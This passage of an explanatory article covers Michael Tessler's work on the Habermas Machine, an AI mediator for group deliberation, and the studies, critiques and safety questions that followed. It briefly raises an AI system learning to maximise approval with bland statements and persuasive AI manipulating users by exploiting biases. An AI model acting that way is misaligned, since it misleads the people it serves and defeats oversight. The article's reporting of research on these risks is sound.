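A voting rule, known as a social choice rule, then combines the individual rankings into one collective ranking and selects the winner. In 2022 the team had combined scores instead. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a 2025 essay that Tessler co-wrote, explains that combining scores assumes one person's strength of feeling can be compared directly with another's, and that it may reward people who exaggerate. A ranking doesn't record how strongly someone prefers their first choice.

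To illustrate how the election works, consider a hypothetical group of five discussing whether to lower the voting age to 16. For simplicity, the generative model drafts only three statements. Statement A supports votes at 16 in all elections, B supports a trial in local elections, and C supports keeping the age at 18 and teaching more politics in schools.

| Participant | Opinion | Predicted ranking |
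|---|---|---|
| Asha | People who pay tax at 16 should vote | A, B, C |
| Tom | The young have the most at stake | A, B, C |
| Mei | Unsure, but open to an experiment | B, C, A |
| Greg | Sixteen is too young | C, B, A |
| Ruth | Most teenagers know too little about politics | C, B, A |

The machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. Mei, Greg and Ruth rank B above A, and Asha, Tom and Mei rank B above C. B wins both comparisons three to two, so it wins the election. If only first choices counted, A and C would tie with two votes each and B would come last.

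Sometimes no statement beats all the others, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With three statements, the Schulze method in effect ignores the narrowest of these wins. With more statements, it compares chains of wins by the narrowest win in each.

The team also wanted a rule whose result would not change when near-duplicates were added, since 16 drafts from one model are likely to include some. If there were a fourth statement almost identical to A, Asha might vote for one version and Tom for the other under a count of first choices, and C would win. Under the Schulze method, B would still win because it beats both versions by three to two.

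The machine repeats this process to produce several winning statements, usually four according to the online explainer *Habermas Machine*. The participants rank these themselves, and the Schulze method uses their rankings to pick the group's choice. Each participant then writes a criticism of the chosen statement. Greg, for example, might object that statement B treats a lower voting age as inevitable. The generative model drafts new statements from the criticisms, the original opinions and the winning statement, and the simulated and real elections take place again. Finally, everyone chooses between the initial winner and the revised one.

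### Tests against people and simpler systems

In all, 5,734 people in the UK took part, some in training the system and others in testing it. For the comparison with human mediators, the team formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay for writing statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, and the difference remained after accounting for those statements' greater length (126 words on average against 105).

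A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. The panel saw no reliable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The mediators were ordinary participants who had received brief training, so the result does not show that the machine is better than a professional. The comparison also left out the criticism stage, which a human mediator might have used well.

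Three more sets of groups, with 1,692 participants, were used to compare the full machine with versions without the fine-tuning or the simulated election. According to the 2025 essay, the election contributed most to people's endorsement of the statements. The quality of its predicted votes depends heavily on training data. In a supplementary test, the small reward model predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model that was given instructions but not fine-tuned for the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, so the gap may be different with today's models.

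Criticism helped too, with 64% to 68% of final choices favouring the revised statement over the initial one. People may value something more after working on it, so the team ran another test with 245 participants. Everyone wrote criticisms, but the machine was given them for only some of the statements participants then saw. The groups ranked statements higher when the machine had access to the criticisms.

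### Changes of mind

Before and after the discussions, participants said how far they agreed with a plain position, such as "Taxes are too high". Tessler and colleagues measured how divided each group was by subtracting the smaller camp's share from the larger camp's. A group split 80% to 20% scores 60 points, and an even split scores zero. The score rose by about eight points on average. The Taipei Times (2024) explained this as four people in 100 changing sides on an evenly split issue. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise amounts to about one such switch in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 23% to 39%.

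In a test of whether learning what others think is enough to bring people closer together, 372 participants read and rated each other's opinions without any group statement. Their scores did not change, so the mediation had an effect that reading opinions did not. That effect may not have required an AI system, though, since an exploratory analysis of the experiment with human mediators found a similar convergence in the rounds where the human's statement had beaten the machine's.

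Participants reported no change of view in 60% of rounds and a move towards the group's opinion in 30%.

When a group started out divided, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. A system that simply flattered the larger side could produce this tilt, so Tessler and colleagues examined the statements themselves. They used a language model to turn each text into a list of 768 numbers, which can be treated as a point in space, and drew a line between the points for "agree" and "disagree". Each text's position along the line gave a rough measure of its stance. The measure had a correlation of 0.64 with the positions that participants reported. The team then looked for the weight *w* that best fitted

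$$g = w\,m + (1-w)\,M$$

where *g* is the position of the group statement, *m* that of the minority's opinions and *M* that of the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of these groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 after the criticisms. The likely reason is that a statement close to the majority's view draws objections from the minority, and the revision takes them in. People still preferred the revised statements overall, so the extra weight for the minority did not cost the statements their general support.

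### A representative sample

Most participants came from an online platform for paid tasks. To test the machine on a better cross-section of the public, the team worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for citizens' assemblies. It recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions. They endorsed the statements about as much as earlier participants had, and division again fell.

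Because all the groups had the same questions, the team could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They did on five of the nine. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The evidence was weaker for the other three shifts, towards encouraging national pride, raising the minimum wage and reaching net zero emissions. Views on Brexit did not change.

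A politically slanted machine could also push separate groups in the same direction. Tessler and colleagues found no statistically significant link between how far a group's statements leaned towards one side and how many members moved to that side. The estimate was positive but imprecise, so a small influence remains possible.

### Limits

The machine does not check facts, keep people on topic or moderate what they write. Tessler and colleagues warn that ill-informed or harmful opinions can lead to an ill-informed or harmful statement. Summerfield told The Naked Scientists that when the team tested silly, irrelevant messages, the model mostly ignored them. A confident falsehood that is on topic is harder to filter out. Real citizens' assemblies hear from experts for this reason, but the online version had no such stage. The team says that for real decisions, the machine should be one part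 of a larger process with carefully selected participants.

All the participants lived in the UK and discussed British issues in groups of up to five. The team expects the method to work elsewhere and, with newer language models, for hundreds of people at once, but did not test either.

A high rating for a group statement also does not prove that the members agree on the issue. Some may endorse it as a fair record of a disagreement, which Tessler and colleagues count as a form of common ground. At a talk he and Bakker gave in February 2025, an audience member asked whether the machine helps people reason their way to agreement or only collects agreement that already exists. According to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), Tessler acknowledged that the approach is "minimally deliberative" and loses the emotional cues and personal bonds of a face-to-face meeting. He suggested combining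 the machine with face-to-face meetings.

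## Since 2024: democracy, human values and the safety of language models

Tessler was still a senior research scientist at DeepMind in May 2026, according to his profile at the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. The profile describes him as deeply interested in using language models to help many more people deliberate. The fullest statement of his position is *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, which the institute published in August 2025 and which appeared as a preprint in January 2026. He and his DeepMind colleague Georgina Evans are joint first authors, with nine co-authors including Bakker, Botvinick and Summerfield.

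### From five people to a thousand

The essay opens with the US system for allocating donor kidneys. In the early 2000s, Americans began to question whether it was fair, and patients, doctors and advocates took part in public consultations. These led to a new algorithm that weighs ten factors. Both doctors and patients praised it, but the process took 20 years.

The political scientist James Fishkin has argued that mass participation, political equality and real deliberation are hard to achieve together, a problem known as Fishkin's trilemma. A national vote includes everyone and counts them equally, but it doesn't require anyone to think the issue through. Online forums are open to all and contain plenty of argument, but organised interests can dominate them. Fishkin's deliberative polls, in which a representative sample studies and discusses an issue, achieve equality and deliberation but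 are hard to run with large numbers of people. Tessler, Evans and colleagues ask whether a system like the Habermas Machine, which had worked with groups of up to five, could make the three goals easier to combine.

They look for fairness in each of the machine's three steps: drafting statements, predicting how each person would rank them, and counting the predicted votes. Counting is the easiest to make fair, because the voting rule is explicit and people can change it openly, for example to give minorities more weight.

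The predicted rankings are a bigger problem. In the voting-age example above, suppose the reward model wrongly put statement C ahead of B on the ballot of Mei, the undecided participant. C would then beat both rivals by three to two and replace B as the winner. Such errors are especially unfair if they fall mostly on the same people, and language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of those who write in non-standard English. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest that the count could allow for the model's uncertainty about a person, the system could ask that person a clarifying question, or participants could see and correct their predicted rankings.

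Fair votes are of little use if every draft ignores someone's view. The 2024 machine's only safeguard against this was a check for exact duplicates. The essay proposes that the drafts as a set should ideally reflect the mix of opinions in the group, while individual drafts try out different compromises. This is hard to measure because a good compromise may not closely resemble any of the original opinions.

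With larger groups, checking a model's output is now a bigger obstacle than fitting all the opinions into its input, because the amount of text a model can read at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. Nobody can easily tell whether a paragraph summarising 1,000 opinions has left some out or added a view that no participant expressed. A system that learns to maximise approval might also produce something short and bland. AI safety researchers use the term scalable oversight for this kind of problem, in which people have to supervise work that they can't readily judge.

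One possible answer is to have other AI models criticise the statement or debate its accuracy. Another, which Tessler, Evans and colleagues consider perhaps the most promising, is to divide the task. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then merge the tables' statements in groups of ten, and merge the ten results into one. Each of the 111 statements would be based on only ten texts, so a person could read all the texts used for any one of them. Residents could also follow their own opinion through three successive statements.

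The essay includes no test of this scheme, which could lose minority views. If one resident in ten holds a view and those residents are spread evenly across the tables, each table has one of them. If the table statements omit the view, it never reaches the later stages, although 100 people hold it.

More recent evidence also suggests that AI assistance can make people worse at catching errors. Rishub Jain, a co-author of the essay, led a study of this with a different team (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*). They collected judgements from 416 people on tasks such as deciding whether an AI agent's plan was safe, and took the most common answer among three people for each question. On questions that the AI model got wrong, these answers were right 36% to 37% of the time without help, and 21% or 22% of the time with help. The help was either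 three candidate answers or a breakdown of the task into parts, some of which the model had already filled in. People with help did better on the questions that the model got right, which suggests that they were relying on its answers.

None of these tasks involved summarising opinions, and other kinds of help may work better. But the second method resembles the essay's proposal to divide the work. On one set of questions, the model filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers. Merging in stages would have the same weakness if residents approved the table statements without reading what went into them.

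### Common ground and its critics

Tessler, Evans and colleagues take their idea of common ground from linguistics, where it means the propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe them. A group can therefore have common ground without agreeing on the issue. Its members might endorse a statement of shared values, or one that sets out where they agree and differ. They might also accept an outcome they dislike because they consider the process fair. In each case, the AI system only proposes a statement, which people can criticise, revise, approve or reject. The essay describes possible uses, from neighbourhood associations to, more speculatively, negotiations between states over the text of an agreement.

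Some political theorists object to making agreement the aim of deliberation. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions the kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarises Volpe as arguing that Habermas does not hold that deliberation should be organised to reach consensus, and that a system that optimises for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason things out together.

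In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), Palomo Hernández argues that the machine overvalues agreement, confines participation to private writing, and limits people to supplying and rating opinions. He also objects to how DeepMind chose the topics, which involved generating candidate questions with a language model and removing those likely to provoke extreme or offensive replies. He argues that the project also works as marketing for Google, because people who see AI as socially useful may demand less regulation. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (2025), which he wrote with Alvaro Oleart, argues more broadly against treating democracy's problems as technical ones.

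The essay partly answers the criticism about consensus by defining common ground broadly, so that a statement that sets out a disagreement counts as success. It also argues that AI should not collapse opinions "into a forced perspective". But the machine still selects the statement that it predicts people will rank highest, and nothing in that process favours an honest account of a conflict over a comfortable compromise. On the choice of topics, the essay suggests that similar tools could help the public set its own agenda, which the 2024 experiments did not attempt.

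A related suspicion is that the machine wins approval with vague wording that each side can read in its own way. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested this on the machine's own statements. Bakker was one of the team. They measured the ambiguity of a statement by asking whether it would permit various concrete actions. If a share *x* of the raters think it permits an action, the ambiguity score for that action is

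$$4x(1-x)$$

The score is 1 when raters split evenly, 0.36 when they split 90 to 10, and 0 when they all agree. A statement's overall score is the average across actions.

In groups that started out divided, people were less likely to agree strongly with the more ambiguous statements and more likely to agree slightly or be neutral. The share who disagreed hardly changed. Vagueness therefore seems to have weakened support without reducing opposition, which counts against the suspicion. However, the raters were language models. In the one comparison with human raters, on university speech rules, the models' scores and the human scores had a correlation of only 0.48.

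Even a clear statement with wide support may not show that people have deliberated. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, points out that the 2024 results rest on how people ranked the machine's statements. In his view, the rankings can't show whether participants worked through one another's reasons or the machine simply found words that everyone could accept. He recommends a measure from political science, the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank a set of policies, before and after they deliberate. The index is

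$$\mathrm{DRI} = 1 - \frac{2}{n}\sum_{(i,j)} \left|\,c_{ij} - p_{ij}\,\right|$$

where *n* is the number of pairs of participants, $c_{ij}$ is the correlation between two people's ratings of the considerations, and $p_{ij}$ is the correlation between their policy rankings. Two people with correlations of 0.8 and 0.8 score 1. If they rate the considerations alike (0.8) but rank the policies quite differently (0.2), they score −0.2. People who disagree about both can also score highly, so the index rewards consistent reasoning and not agreement.

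The 2024 study found that mediation reduced division while reading other people's opinions had no effect, so the group statements contributed to the reduction. But people can become less divided without reasoning better, and the essay treats the quality of deliberation as a separate problem, one the machine was not designed to address. Flechtner's objection remains unanswered, although a new experiment using this index could address it.

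### Trust and honesty

Tessler, Evans and colleagues concede that people who never meet have little chance to build trust or empathy, but note that participants may be more candid in private, where nobody will judge them. They argue that the right trade-off depends on the purpose. Trust may matter more in resolving a conflict than in drafting a document, though a policy that everyone supports on paper can fail if the people who must carry it out distrust one another. In surveys after the 2024 experiments, participants felt most of the time that they had influenced the outcome, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

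Such surveys may be a poor guide to how an AI system affects a group. Another DeepMind team, which did not include Tessler, studied language models that facilitated live text discussions. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three decided how to divide a real donation budget of $7,200 among charities. The AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they shifted the share that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants still preferred discussions with a facilitator, mainly because these felt more inclusive, even though people's contributions were no more equal than without one.

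The discussions lasted only five minutes, and a facilitator in a live chat has a different job from a mediator that drafts statements. The result still weakens the essay's reply, because feeling included and having an equal part in the discussion turned out to be different. No one yet knows whether mediated groups trust each other less afterwards, or whether that makes their agreements less durable.

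The essay has even less of an answer to the worry that participants may misstate their views. The machine's design depends on their being sincere. Counting rankings instead of scores removes one reason to exaggerate, but the machine predicts those rankings from what people write, so they can still exaggerate in their writing. The 2024 results suggest a motive for doing so. The minority's influence on the group statement rose after the criticism stage, so someone who expects to lose might gain by exaggerating their objections. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that people could learn to manipulate the system after using it repeatedly, and call for research on detecting insincere input and rewarding honesty. The experiments offer little guidance on this problem because no real decision depended on them.

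### AI agents in place of people

If language models could deliberate as people do, they might represent those who lack the time to take part. Flechtner reports 1,980 runs with groups of five AI agents, using leading models from late 2025 and topics from 12 real citizens' assemblies. In two thirds of the runs the agents held a discussion, and the rest served as a baseline. The table compares the discussions with human ones. The tone score measures qualities such as respect and giving reasons. The AI figures in the last two rows come from agents given explicit instructions on how to deliberate well.

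| Measure | AI agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of discussion (0 to 4) | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Gain in Deliberative Reason Index | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Diversity of views at the start | 6.5 | 18.8 |

The agents were polite and gave reasons, but they rarely defended incompatible positions. Human groups converged as they talked, while the AI groups diverged slightly. In a small follow-up, having agents play characters based on real participants' answers made them more diverse than the human groups but did not make their reasoning more consistent.

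These findings are more damaging to systems in which AI agents supply both the opinions and the criticisms. They don't show that the Habermas Machine fails, because people supply both there. *DEBATE* (2025), by Chuang, Tu and colleagues, with Tessler sixth of 11 authors, provides a way to test such agents against human behaviour. The team recorded the messages and privately reported opinions of about 2,800 Americans who debated 107 controversial topics in groups. When language models played the participants, the simulated groups' opinions did not develop as the real groups' had. Further training made the models' messages look more human in features such as length, but improved the match in meaning much less.

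*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), which Bakker co-authored, describes a public website where AI agents represent absent users in deliberation instead of mediating between people. Each agent interviews its user, stores notes on the answers and then joins discussions on its own. It writes an opinion, ranks the candidate group statements and can add another. The system picks the winning statement with the Schulze method, as the Habermas Machine does.

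The agents' opinions were more alike when the agents worked from stored notes than when they had interviewed the user about the topic (average similarity of 0.75 against 0.65, where 1 means identical). Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Users could correct anything their agent wrote, but only eight of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent on the site ever revised one. Most users were not present when their agent acted. This is a problem for any plan that relies on people to approve or reject what an AI system proposes, because a right to object protects them only if they use it.

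### Describing a person's values in words

Both a mediator and a representative have to predict what a particular person would think. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), Sorensen criticises most earlier alignment research for assuming that everyone has the same preferences. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), by Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, proposes a way to represent how people differ. Tessler is fourth of its nine authors, who also include Evans, Bakker and Goodman, who supervised Tessler's doctorate.

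The method uses two language models. The first takes a small set of a person's past ratings, such as whether they found certain comments offensive, and writes a value profile, a short description of the values that might explain those ratings. A profile might describe someone who puts free expression ahead of politeness but objects to attacks on religion. The second model receives only this profile and a new item, and estimates the probability of each rating the person could give.

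To find out how much the description loses, Sorensen and colleagues compared predictions from the profile with predictions from the original ratings. Let *L* be the average surprise, in bits, when the second model learns the person's actual rating. Better predictions mean less surprise. The share of useful information that survives is then

$$\frac{L_{\text{nothing}} - L_{\text{profile}}}{L_{\text{nothing}} - L_{\text{ratings}}}$$

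where the subscripts show what the model knows about the person. With invented numbers, suppose the surprise is 2.00 bits when the model knows nothing, 1.80 when it has the past ratings and 1.85 when it has the profile. The profile then preserves 0.15/0.20, or 75%, of the useful information. In the real tests, profiles preserved more than 70%. They also predicted ratings better than demographic information such as age or gender did. Grouping people by similar profiles explained more of their disagreements than the most informative demographic grouping.

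The original ratings still predict better than the profiles, so the main argument for profiles is that people can read them. Someone who finds a mistake can edit a sentence and change the predictions, whereas the Habermas Machine's reward model gives only scores. This could help with the essay's proposal to let participants correct predictions about themselves, although few Habermolt users made such corrections. Accurate predictions also don't show that a profile describes the values a person actually holds, because several different sets of values could lead to the same ratings.

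### Persuasion and institutions

A system that knows a person's values could also use them to influence that person. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), led by Seliem El-Sayed, lists Tessler 17th among its 20 authors. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound arguments, from manipulation, which exploits people's biases or misrepresents information. They argue that earlier safety work concentrated on harmful outcomes, such as someone losing money, and gave too little attention to the process of persuasion. Manipulation can harm a person's autonomy even if the resulting choice is a good one. The paper maps the mechanisms involved and suggests ways to reduce the harm, including tests in which evaluators try to make a model manipulate people.

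The same distinction matters for an idea in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*. An AI assistant could make discussions better informed by teaching participants about the issue and helping them express their views before the group deliberates. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that the rapport built in such conversations increases the risk of manipulation.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a position paper by Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues that an AI system could follow its operator's intentions perfectly and still do harm, because a company's goals may conflict with what other people value. It concludes that the institutions that build and govern AI need aligning too. Tessler is 31st of 33 authors, so the paper's claims are not a good guide to his own opinions. The paper calls for richer models of value that can separate lasting values from passing wants and take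 account of people's social relationships. It criticises representing values as preference rankings, which the Habermas Machine relies on, or as unstructured text, which is the form value profiles take.
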